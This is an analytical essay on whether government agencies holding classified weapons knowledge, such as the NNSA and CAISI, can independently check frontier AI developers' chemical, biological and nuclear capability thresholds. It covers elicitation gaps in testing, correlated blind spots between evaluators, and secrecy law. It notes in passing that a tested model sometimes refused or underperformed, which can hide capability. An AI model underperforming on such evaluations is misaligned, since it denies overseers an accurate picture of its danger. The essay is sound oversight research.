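# Classified government knowledge of weapons hazards as a check on AI developers' capability thresholds

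## Capability thresholds, and who holds the knowledge behind them

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer treats a model as dangerous and adds further safeguards or limits. The companies that build the most advanced models, often called frontier models, publish these thresholds in safety policies they write themselves. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. Both policies cover the risk that a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

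Developers set most of the thresholds, run most of the tests and announce the results. They know their models better than anyone outside the company does, but they mostly lack knowledge of weapons. Governments have spent more than eighty years building nuclear weapons and watching others try to, and some of them once ran chemical and biological programmes as well. They keep much of what they learned secret. That knowledge could provide a second source of expertise and change decisions that would otherwise rest on the developer's word. How much it could change them depends on what goes into a threshold.

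### One threshold, taken apart

In a system card, a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model in two versions. Fable, the version for general release, has the stricter safeguards. Anthropic applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in the card, CB-1 and CB-2. Each has five elements: the harm feared, the uplift that counts, the measurement, the cut-off, and what follows when a model crosses it. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than with other available means.

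| Element | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Use of a known chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Design and use of a new one |
| Uplift that counts | Significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Standing in for a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Measurement | Trials with experts and non-experts; three automated virology and DNA tests | The same human trials; two automated tests of predicting and designing biological sequences |
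| Cut-off | A judgement by Anthropic, informed by score marks | A judgement by Anthropic, informed by score marks and expert ratings |
| What follows | Filters, access controls and security against theft of the model | Threshold not crossed, but Anthropic widened its biology safeguards anyway |

Making "catastrophic damage" testable requires knowing which agents could kill on that scale, which steps in making and spreading them most people fail at, and why earlier attempts failed. Studying the AI model doesn't reveal any of this. It requires hazard knowledge, which is knowledge of how a weapon or attack works, which steps are hard, and what adversaries have tried.

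The uplift element also depends on hazard knowledge, though less obviously. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 includes the factual claim that scarce human expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to new chemical and biological weapons. If that is right, a model that replaces the scarce expert removes the barrier. But if the main barrier is materials, production at scale or unwritten hands-on skill, CB-2 is defined around the wrong step. The evidence on which barrier matters most comes from the history of state programmes and failed plots, and governments hold much of it.

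Measured uplift also depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's expert raters give a model 0 if it offers nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which concerns meaningful help to novices compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a report on a chemistry test for government use, describes uplift as help beyond the user's existing knowledge. So a model that recites a textbook page to someone who doesn't know the material provides uplift by the definition in FedScoop but scores 0 on Anthropic's scale.

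The developer has the advantage in measurement, which requires model knowledge, meaning knowledge of what an AI system can do and how to bring out its full ability in a test. The released version of a Claude model refuses many weapons-related requests, so a naive test would record a refusal as an inability. Anthropic therefore ran its human trials and CB-1 tests largely on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the safeguards. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. Anthropic suspects it also showed some of the model's scientific weaknesses more strongly than the final version does, and says this modestly reduces its confidence in the result.

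*Review of the CB risk determination*, written by outside reviewers, raises a similar worry about one of the automated tests, in which a model predicts and designs RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), worth about $50 at list price. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They infer that the test may understate the model's ability, though they concede they cannot be certain without more information.

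Measuring a model's capability still requires someone who understands the hazard. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that passes gene-synthesis companies' screening, because the automatic grading can pass designs that would not work and fail some that might. A score on such a test means little until a biologist has checked it. The chemistry ratings have a different problem, which is that they came from only three experts. Two found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 out of 4. Three ratings are too few to show whether the third expert used the model poorly or was the only one to notice that its answers were useless.

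The cut-off is the least technical element of the threshold. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, compared with the human experts' average of 0.221, which Anthropic uses as the mark. Anthropic concludes only that the model "may" cross CB-1. It says that no one can easily settle the matter with full confidence, and it treats the threshold as crossed as a precaution.

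Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, even though the model passed at least the lower mark on both sequence tests and matched the best performers in the US labour market on the RNA test. It did so because its expert testers reported that the model had weak original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. The outside reviewers agree with the conclusion but object that it depends on the subjective ratings of what may be fewer than ten experts.

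Deciding where the line ought to go is harder still. Modest help is dangerous if many people with science degrees want such a weapon and fail only for lack of advice. It matters much less if hardly anyone tries, or if those who try fail at a later step that advice does not fix. Intelligence agencies are better placed than AI companies to estimate how many people try and why they fail. Neither virologists nor machine-learning engineers have any special authority on the remaining question of how much risk to accept.

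Developers currently set their own capability thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic (2026) says that version 3.3 of its policy, effective 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires that the model could replace a world-leading specialist, and Anthropic presents the change as a clarification. The change appears to mean that a model must be more capable before the threshold applies. The new wording may also describe the danger more accurately, but a reader would need knowledge of weapons hazards to judge whether it corrects the policy or only weakens it.

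Finally, a threshold determines which safeguards apply. For a model at CB-1, Anthropic runs classifiers (automated filters that check exchanges with the model in real time), controls who may be exempt from them, pays people who report flaws, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. Building a classifier requires knowledge of the model, while deciding what it should block requires knowledge of the hazards.

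Anthropic's safeguards do not match its two thresholds exactly. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub, a page of model summaries, that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both released in September, count as CB-1 but not CB-2. Yet Opus 5.5 has the wider safeguards, which also restrict some legitimate biology research, and Sonnet 5.5 does not, because Anthropic judges it well below Opus 5.5 at the work that novel weapons would require. The company is in effect using a finer scale than the one it has defined. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more categorical. It commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and to require safeguards during development as well for a model that reaches "Critical". OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

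### Why neither side can set it alone

A weapons laboratory that wrote the threshold and ran the tests by itself would describe the harm well and know which questions matter. But it would probably underestimate the model by testing a version that refuses to answer, allowing too little computing time, or asking each question only once. A developer working alone would get more out of the model but may not know which answers matter. It could raise an alarm over facts found in any library and overlook a dull-looking detail that solves the hard step.

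Marina Favaro, Anthropic's national security policy lead, said in a statement in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* that industry leads in building frontier models, while the federal government has "unique expertise" for evaluating certain national security risks.

In biology and chemistry, a developer can close part of the gap by bringing in outside specialists. Anthropic built several of its tests with companies and non-profit groups, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. But the developer still decides which tests to run and what the results mean. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision point out that Anthropic gave outside parties a near-final version to examine for other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. A government agency could have made one in private, but the public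 has only the developer's account.

Adding an overseer does not automatically solve this. An overseer that cannot test models on its own relies first on the developer's choice of tests, then on the developer's version of the model, and then on the developer's explanation of why a low score is really low or a high one harmless. Each step is sensible, because the developer does know more. But the overseer ends up with no independent standard, and it finds the developer's judgement sound for the same reasons the developer did. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. If the overseer would have agreed whatever the truth was, its agreement is no evidence that the developer is right.

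Hazard knowledge is valuable here because it is one thing an overseer does not have to get from the developer. An agency that knows from its own records which step stopped a past weapons programme can ask whether the model helps with that step, even if the developer never thought to test for it. Unfortunately, governments are least willing to share the best of this knowledge.

### How secrecy works

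The United States sorts most classified information by the damage its release would do. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, set out three levels: Confidential, for information whose disclosure could damage national security; Secret, for serious damage; and Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage. Britain uses Official, Secret and Top Secret.

To see such information, a person needs a clearance, which is official permission given to an individual after a background investigation. The clearance must be at the right level, and the person must also have a "need to know", meaning that a specific task requires that specific information. An engineer at an AI company who gets a Top Secret clearance to help run one test does not gain access to everything else at that level, and may not discuss the results with an uncleared colleague.

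The Atomic Energy Act created a separate legal category for nuclear weapons information, called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists unless the government has formally released it, whereas other information becomes classified only when an official decides that it should be. The government interprets the Act as covering even a weapon design that a private person works out from published physics.

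Chemistry and biology have no equivalent. In those fields, officials can classify only what the government owns, produces or controls, and most of the underlying science is published in open journals. This is one reason a government's advantage over developers is much smaller on chemical and biological weapons.

Agencies must protect controlled unclassified information even though it is not classified. It includes some export-controlled technical data. Reading it requires a lawful government purpose but no clearance, and its holders may not publish it freely. A Secret test result can therefore be declassified and still never reach the public.

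### The agencies

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. It knows more about weapons hazards than any other body in this field, and it has tested Claude models since April 2024.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an executive order, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its parent institute, NIST, says in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that the center's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations,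 with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

The centre convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government, to provide expertise it lacks. Agency evaluators can take part in tests and give feedback through the taskforce, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, leads classified testing of models' cyber abilities. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, its director both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement for having no outside validation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models.

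These bodies are unequal, which bears on the worry about borrowed judgement. The NNSA brings knowledge that no developer has. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that in November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It has some capacity, since by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. But a small agency without a permanent director will find it hard to build its own expertise, and CAISI is the agency that industry deals with first.

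Whether government knowledge can be an effective check on developers depends on three questions. Does it change who decides whether a model is dangerous, or does it only inform the developer's decision? When part of the evidence is secret, what is missing from the published reasons? On which risks do governments know nothing that developers don't already know?

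## When a second expert can correct a developer's judgement

An agency that knows things the developer doesn't may still leave the developer's decision exactly as it was. It may never get to test the model, it may want the same answer the developer wants, or it may find a danger and have no means of acting on it. To act as a counterweight, meaning a second source of expertise that can change the developer's decision, an agency needs five things:

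1. **Knowledge the developer lacks.** For weapons, this is mostly hazard knowledge.
2. **Its own access to the model.** The agency runs its own tests, on a version that doesn't refuse, using methods it has chosen itself.
3. **Interests that differ from the developer's.** It stands to lose if a dangerous model is cleared, and it has no strong reason of its own to want a clean result.
4. **Power over the outcome.** Its finding can delay, limit or stop a release even if the developer disagrees.
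5. **Reasons others can test.** Someone outside both organisations can examine the evidence and say that the agency got it wrong.

An agency can meet any of these in part. The case for them comes from three results in economics and some arithmetic about tests.

### What an interested expert leaves out

The standard model of biased advice has one expert and one decision-maker. The expert knows something the decision-maker doesn't, the decision affects both, and they would choose differently. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium the expert never reports exactly what it knows. It reports only a range within which the truth lies. The advice is more informative when the two want similar things. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in part of the proof and corrected them. The theorem stands.)

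To see why, suppose a model's danger is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agency wants safeguards that match the danger, and the developer wants them weaker by 0.1. If the agency believed precise figures, a developer with a model at 0.8 would report 0.7. The agency would expect this and add 0.1 back, the developer would then lower its figure further, and soon the agency could learn nothing from the figures.

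The developer can still report truthfully if it only has to choose between two broad categories. If "low" covers everything up to 0.7 and "high" covers the rest, the agency responds with the midpoint of the reported category, 0.35 or 0.85. A developer with a model at 0.8 wants safeguards of 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it truthfully reports "high". The line is at 0.7 because a developer with a model there wants safeguards of 0.6, halfway between the two responses. The agency learns something, but it can't tell a model at 0.1 from one at 0.65. If the developer wanted safeguards weaker by 0.25 or more, even two categories wouldn't work, and the agency would learn nothing from its report.

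The result assumes that the expert faces no penalty for a false report and that nobody can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with a second family of models, in which the expert can withhold information but can't lie about it. Developers' reports partly fit both. Anyone with access to the AI model could rerun a virology test and compare scores, but a judgement that the model has weak original ideas is much harder to check.

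When a developer's claim can be checked, the main worry is what the developer left out. An overseer who knows the hazards can treat a missing test as a bad sign, even without a laboratory of its own.

The model also assumes that the expert knows the truth, but the developer often doesn't. Anthropic treated its lower chemical and biological threshold as crossed because it could not determine whether it had been. Even an honest developer can clear a dangerous AI model by mistake, and better incentives won't prevent that.

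### Two experts who want the same thing

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two have opposing biases, but never helps if they are biased in the same direction. Even then, with opposing biases, a single round of advice doesn't reveal the whole truth, but a longer debate can if the experts can rebut each other.

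A second expert who wants stronger safeguards has a strong reason to expose a first expert who understates the danger, and the first expert knows this. A second expert who, like the first, wants weaker safeguards has no reason to do so.

Governments may not be a reliable counterweight to developers, because they may want strong models too, whether for economic growth or from fear that a rival country will get ahead. An agency that tests a model's ability to break into computer networks may work alongside people who would like to use that ability. If the agency favours release for its own reasons, its agreement with the developer is weak evidence that either of them is being candid.

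The size of the problem depends on the hazard. Probably no government would gain from helping strangers build a nuclear weapon, and any government would expect blame if a model it had cleared turned out to have helped. On nuclear weapons, the agency's interests therefore probably differ from the developer's in a way that makes the agency a useful check. On cyber attack, the government is a possible customer, which could bias it towards clearing a model. It may also be biased towards declaring a model dangerous to restrict who else can have it, which would make it a better check on an optimistic developer but not a neutral one.

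The claim that a like-minded second expert never helps assumes that both experts already know everything relevant, as they do in Krishna and Morgan's model. The second expert could then help only by making the advice more honest. But a weapons laboratory and an AI company know different things, so even a laboratory that shared all of the company's hopes for a model could notice a danger the company had missed. Shared interests therefore weaken an agency's ability to check a company's candour much more than its ability to catch the company's honest mistakes.

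The model also has a decision-maker who is separate from both experts. When a developer applies a threshold it wrote itself, it is both an expert and the decision-maker, so it chooses between the government's advice and its own.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that in some settings experts reveal less when the decision-maker is better informed or when other experts are present, and that this can leave the decision-maker worse off. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that what it learns from its own tests simply adds to what the developer was already telling it.

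### Authority without information

Could a government solve this by taking the decision itself? *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The superior becomes fully informed with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing without information could be worse.

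Call the value of her favourite project *B*, and suppose the subordinate's favourite is worth on average a fraction *α* of that to her. Her expected payoff is then

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her investigation.

The second term covers cases in which a superior has the right to decide but her subordinate actually decides. Similarly, if an agency has a legal veto but can form its own view of only one model in five, it is approving the developer's proposals on the other four.

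Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including overload, urgency, and having several superiors who must all agree before they can intervene. A superior who waits for the subordinate's report before starting her own inquiry may have no time left to disagree, which they say usually happens to outside members of a thesis jury. An agency that first sees a model shortly before its release date faces much the same problem.

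A footnote in the paper gives an exception. If one of the possible projects would do real harm, and the subordinate can produce evidence that the superior can verify, even an ignorant superior can use her veto by refusing to approve anything until she has seen proof that it isn't the harmful project. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that developers, who know their models best, must demonstrate safety before release. The agency would still have to recognise a good demonstration, which for weapons again requires hazard knowledge.

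Formal authority also has drawbacks. In the model, a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into investigating. If his interests differ enough from his superior's, he also shares less with her, since a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. A subordinate with the right to decide can't be overruled, so he always gains when she is better informed. This is an argument for voluntary testing agreements, under which the developer keeps the decision and so has less to lose by sharing what it knows.

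But voluntary agreements leave the government with little influence in the cases that matter most. An informed subordinate with formal authority, which the developer has under these agreements, does what he prefers. The superior's knowledge changes the result only when the subordinate has none of his own. This gives the government more room to influence decisions about nuclear weapons than it suggests, because a developer may have no informed view of them. The government has much less room on cyber abilities, which developers study closely themselves.

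Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with tax inspection, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing and more checking produces better behaviour. A threshold defined by a fixed test score would resemble tax inspection, but the thresholds described earlier depend on judgement, so the worry about effort applies to them. A developer that expects bad news to stop a release has less reason to look for it. Aghion and Tirole also conclude that a superior should keep the decisions she already understands well from experience, because she then loses little if the subordinate makes less effort. By that reasoning, the case for government authority is strongest on nuclear weapons and weakest where an agency would have to learn the subject from scratch.

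I would not push the analogy much further, and the theory doesn't require it. The model includes only the two parties' gains and losses, whereas a weapon would mostly harm other people. A government might reasonably accept less effort and less candour from a developer in exchange for the ability to stop a catastrophe. It can also write the standard itself, rather than only approve or refuse. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, does this when it sets the "design basis threat", a partly secret description of the attackers a plant must be able to withstand.

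### The same mistake made twice

A second test is much less useful if it fails on the same models as the first. The following example is invented, and nobody knows the real figures.

Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous, and that the developer's test catches 60% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The developer clears 80 of the dangerous ones and 760 of the safe ones, so a model it clears has an 80 in 840 chance of being dangerous, or about 9.5%.

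A government agency now tests those 840 models. It clears 90% of the safe ones in every row of the table, but the number of the developer's 80 misses it catches varies.

| The agency's test | Chance of danger if it agrees the model is safe | Chance of danger if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, catches 90% | 8 in 692, about 1.2% | 72 in 148, about 49% |
| Independent but weaker, catches 50% | 40 in 724, about 5.5% | 40 in 116, about 34% |
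| Misses every dangerous model the developer missed | 80 in 764, about 10% | 0 in 76 |

"Independent" here means that a dangerous model that the developer missed is no more likely than any other dangerous model to get past the agency. If the agency's test is good and independent, its agreement with the developer is very reassuring and its disagreement is alarming, so either result could reasonably change what happens to the model.

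In the last row, the agency's agreement gives no reassurance. When the agency agrees that a model the developer cleared is safe, the chance that the model is dangerous rises slightly, from 9.5% to 10.5%, because all 76 of the cleared models the agency flags are safe. Yet from outside, this agency looks much like the good one, since it employs experts, runs its own test and usually confirms the developer's result.

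The developer misses 40% of these dangerous models, so an agency that misses all of the same ones catches at most 60%. If the agency believes that its test catches 90%, that figure must come from other evidence, perhaps from tests on models whose abilities the testers had managed to bring out in full.

A government agency and a developer are likely to share a blind spot if they test a model the same way. A test measures what a model does under particular conditions, such as the version of the model, the wording of the questions, the tools it may use, the computing time, and the number of attempts. Developers know most about choosing these conditions, so an agency will be tempted to copy their choices. If the developer's method brings out only half of what a model can do, the agency will grade only that half. Its graders may know far more about weapons than the developer's do, but they can't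 spot a dangerous answer that the model never produced.

The tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 show how this could happen. If an agency had accepted Anthropic's imperfect snapshot and the computing budget that outside reviewers questioned, its test would have had the same two problems. Its result would have matched Anthropic's and appeared to confirm it.

Access to the model doesn't by itself make an agency's judgement independent of the developer's. An agency could run the model on its own classified computers and still follow the developer's test procedure. The two may also hire the same contractors, reuse the same questions, or consult specialists who all trained on the same literature.

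The agency shouldn't ignore what the developer knows, since that could leave it with a very poor test. But the middle row of the table suggests how much quality is worth giving up for independence. An independent test that catches only half of the dangerous models is more useful than a copy of the developer's test that catches 60%, because it finds some of the dangerous models the developer missed.

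Economists have studied the related question of whether experts should compare notes before giving advice. Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov (2023) give academic peer review as a typical case in which experts can't compare notes. Elliott, Golub and Kirilenko (2014), in *How sharing information can garble expert's advice*, consider experts who each recommend an action and may weigh kinds of error differently. Sharing information helps these experts avoid errors but can make their advice less useful to the person deciding. This work applies only loosely to AI testing, because the experts share evidence rather than methods for producing it.

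The order of work seems to matter. An agency could first test a model using its own methods and record the result, then learn the developer's methods, test again and compare. That would preserve an independent result while still using the developer's skill. It would also take longer, which is a problem if the agency gets the model late.

### Disagreement needs reasons

Even the good agency in the example is wrong about half the time when it disagrees with the developer. Of the 148 models it flags, 76 are safe. Stopping all 148 would hold back those safe models, and releasing them all would make the second test pointless, so somebody has to look at why the agency flagged each one.

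Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify once it has been shared, from soft information, which amounts to a bare recommendation. A classified finding may be hard information inside the agency but soft information to everyone else. The developer's engineers hear that a model's answer is dangerous but can't see the weapons knowledge behind that judgement, so they can't tell whether the agency found a serious problem or misread a harmless answer.

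Secrecy also undermines the other mechanisms. Krishna and Morgan's longer debate works because each expert can rebut the other, and an engineer can't rebut an argument she isn't allowed to read. The uninformed superior's veto works only if she can verify the evidence she demands. Secrecy may still be justified, since publishing the agency's reasoning could reveal the hard step in making a weapon. But then a few people with clearance, independent of both the agency and the developer, have to do the checking that the public can't.

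## Testing a model against classified nuclear knowledge

The NNSA, a government agency, already runs a second test for nuclear weapons knowledge. It has examined Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge on computers cleared for secret work. Most of what the public knows about the procedure comes from Anthropic's August 2025 account and two Axios news reports, which describe how the test is run but not its results.

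### From the agreement to the feedback

The work began in April 2024 as a voluntary partnership. Anthropic says nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that a private company would struggle to evaluate the risk alone. It doesn't give the terms of the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether NNSA may insist on testing a particular version of a model, or what either side must do if a test goes badly.

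The first model tested was Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios. It was the middle of three sizes, and Anthropic was already selling the more capable Claude 3 Opus. Neither Anthropic nor Axios explains the choice.

Claude normally runs on commercial servers, where NNSA couldn't enter classified questions. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use, and the model then ran in a Top Secret environment. Anthropic believes this was the first time a frontier model had done so. This setup should let NNSA ask questions that Anthropic never sees, which would make the test more independent.

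The drawback is that someone has to move each new model into the classified environment. NNSA tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that was due to run until February 2025, but Anthropic had released the model in June 2024. At least some of the testing therefore came too late to affect the release.

Neither Anthropic nor Axios says whether NNSA tested the models with their safeguards on or off, so refusals could have hidden some of the models' knowledge. Anthropic is more precise in its public system cards, such as the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, where it states that its tests use the final version with safeguards unless it specifies otherwise.

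NNSA staff spent about a year red teaming the models, playing the attacker to try to get dangerous answers. They presumably all had clearances, since they were working in a Top Secret environment. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, what they asked, or whether Claude could run calculations or search documents while it answered. Without those details, it is hard to judge how reliable a finding of no dangerous answers would be. Two physicists asking questions for an afternoon could easily miss something that a team with software tools would find in a month.

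Classified knowledge should help most with judging a model's answers. A physicist outside government can tell whether the textbook physics is right, but a weapons designer can also tell whether an answer would steer a builder away from a serious mistake, and whether a confident answer is worthless. The grades are sensitive too, because if NNSA told an uncleared engineer which of ten answers was correct, it would be confirming weapons information, even if the model had put that answer together from public sources. Neither NNSA's grading scale nor the score at which the agency would become concerned is public.

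All this limits what NNSA can send back. After the year of red teaming, it gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about weapons development, written at a classification level the company's team could read. Anthropic used the list to build an automatic filter, which *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 2025) compares to a spam filter. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. It doesn't say which of its staff, if any, are cleared to hear the full results. If none are, the people who decide on a release are working from a summary, and if only a few are, they can't fully explain their advice to the colleagues who must act on it.

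In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was still working with NNSA on these evaluations, but it didn't name the newer models. The contents page of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The later card for Opus 5 sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological risks, and its contents page lists no nuclear section. NNSA may still be testing every new Claude model, but the Opus 5 card has no nuclear threshold that an alarming finding could change.

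### When the answer itself is secret

The law explains much of this caution, because it makes Restricted Data secret based on its subject, no matter who produces it. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources.

Zhang and Henderson's main precedent is a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a US magazine. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked out an account of how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government accepted that the underlying science was publicly available, but argued that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. A court granted a preliminary injunction against publication. Language models are good at combining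 scattered public facts, so the analogy is natural. But the ruling was only preliminary and, as Zhang and Henderson acknowledge, it isn't binding.

They also think the law may treat models differently depending on how developers release them. If anyone can download a model's weights and retrieve weapons information from them, the weights might be secret as soon as training puts the information in them. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can filter its outputs, perhaps only the outputs are secret.

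A developer faces two problems when testing its own model for nuclear weapons knowledge. Suppose an engineer tries to get the best weapon design she can from an unfiltered model. If she succeeds, she may have Restricted Data on an ordinary laptop. She probably wouldn't know it, because she lacks the knowledge to recognise a good design. Running the test in a government environment, with government graders, deals with both problems.

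The law might even discourage developers from testing their models or warning about the risks. It is a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's own public warnings about nuclear risk could count as evidence that it had reason to believe this. A company that had never tested its model or warned anyone might therefore be in a safer legal position.

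The Atomic Energy Act gives the government some formal authority to back up the voluntary partnership. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is about to violate the Act, and Zhang and Henderson think this power might already prevent the release of certain models. They add that the Energy Secretary or the US nuclear regulator could subpoena a developer to evaluate a model's outputs. I doubt these powers would be easy to use. The government would have to find the problem before the release and persuade a judge that the model reveals secrets, without revealing them itself. But a developer that ignored a serious warning from NNSA would be taking both a legal and a moral risk.

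### An order to test, and its repeal

In October 2024, six months after the partnership began, President Biden tried to make this kind of testing a standing government task. The White House (2024) ordered the Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA, to "seek to develop" within 120 days the ability to run rapid classified and unclassified tests of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. This wording was slightly weaker than the parallel order to the NSA, under which the agency "shall develop" classified cyber tests. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, could not assess nuclear risks, which the memorandum left to the Energy Department.

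On paper, the order settled several of the questions that the public accounts of the Claude tests leave open:

- NNSA was to have computers that could run tests using Restricted Data and classified information about threats.
- It was to write automated tests and update them regularly, as well as let people question models by hand.
- It was to test each model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training or other changes that could bring out more of its ability.
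- It was to arrange the legal and technical means of moving in both companies' private models and models with downloadable weights.

The first evaluation had to be complete within 180 days of the memorandum, and no more than 30 days after NNSA received the model. A 30-day test could fit before a release if the developer supplied the model early enough, but the nuclear provisions neither obliged developers to supply their models nor gave NNSA the power to delay a release. At least once a year, the Energy Department had to send the President an assessment that summarised the findings, recommended any corrective action and judged whether the testing methods were adequate. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the AI Safety Institute would be the main channel for telling the developer.

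All of these deadlines fell after President Trump took office in January 2025. Anthropic's account shows that some testing continued that year. It is unclear whether the department built everything the order described. Its assessments went to the President, so it could have complied in full without leaving a public record.

The order no longer stands. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The new memorandum is mainly about getting advanced AI into military and intelligence work quickly, and its public text contains no order to test models for nuclear risk.

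Some of the memorandum's provisions could still support such tests. The Energy Secretary and other officials are to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red teaming, although the stated purpose is to help secure American AI technology. The NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence are to help produce standard methods for testing AI used in national security. A classified annex, due within 90 days, could also order nuclear testing, and the public would have no way of knowing. The memorandum also leaves agencies' legal authority intact. So NNSA no longer has a public duty to test, but it can continue testing if it and a developer both want to.

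The replacement also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the White House's AI policy. Agency heads may grant waivers for "test and evaluation arrangements", but each waiver lasts at most a year and they must report it to the President's advisers. If a developer had a dispute with the administration over, say, military use of its models, a nuclear test that depended on such a contract would need a waiver to continue. It is odd for a nuclear safety test to depend on this, since the dispute would not make the model any less dangerous.

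### What outsiders can work out for themselves

NNSA's advantage over developers is limited to the gap between what it knows and what a capable outsider could work out. The US government measured part of that gap in the 1960s.

In spring 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would be next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, has collected the surviving documents.

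The designers could use computers at the laboratory for unclassified work but had to avoid all classified information. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, because the managers worried that a raised eyebrow might reveal something. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The project took three years instead of the planned one.

They chose a plutonium implosion design, which they considered harder than the Hiroshima type but more promising. By the end of 1966 they had a final design, apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to make. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck. The laboratory withheld its verdict until after their last briefing there, when James Frank, a veteran designer, told Dobson that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima.

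So by 1967 the government had good evidence that secrecy didn't prevent others from designing a basic fission bomb. Since then, the open literature has grown, computers have become much better, and a language model can read more of that literature than any three people could. I would be surprised if basic design were harder to work out now.

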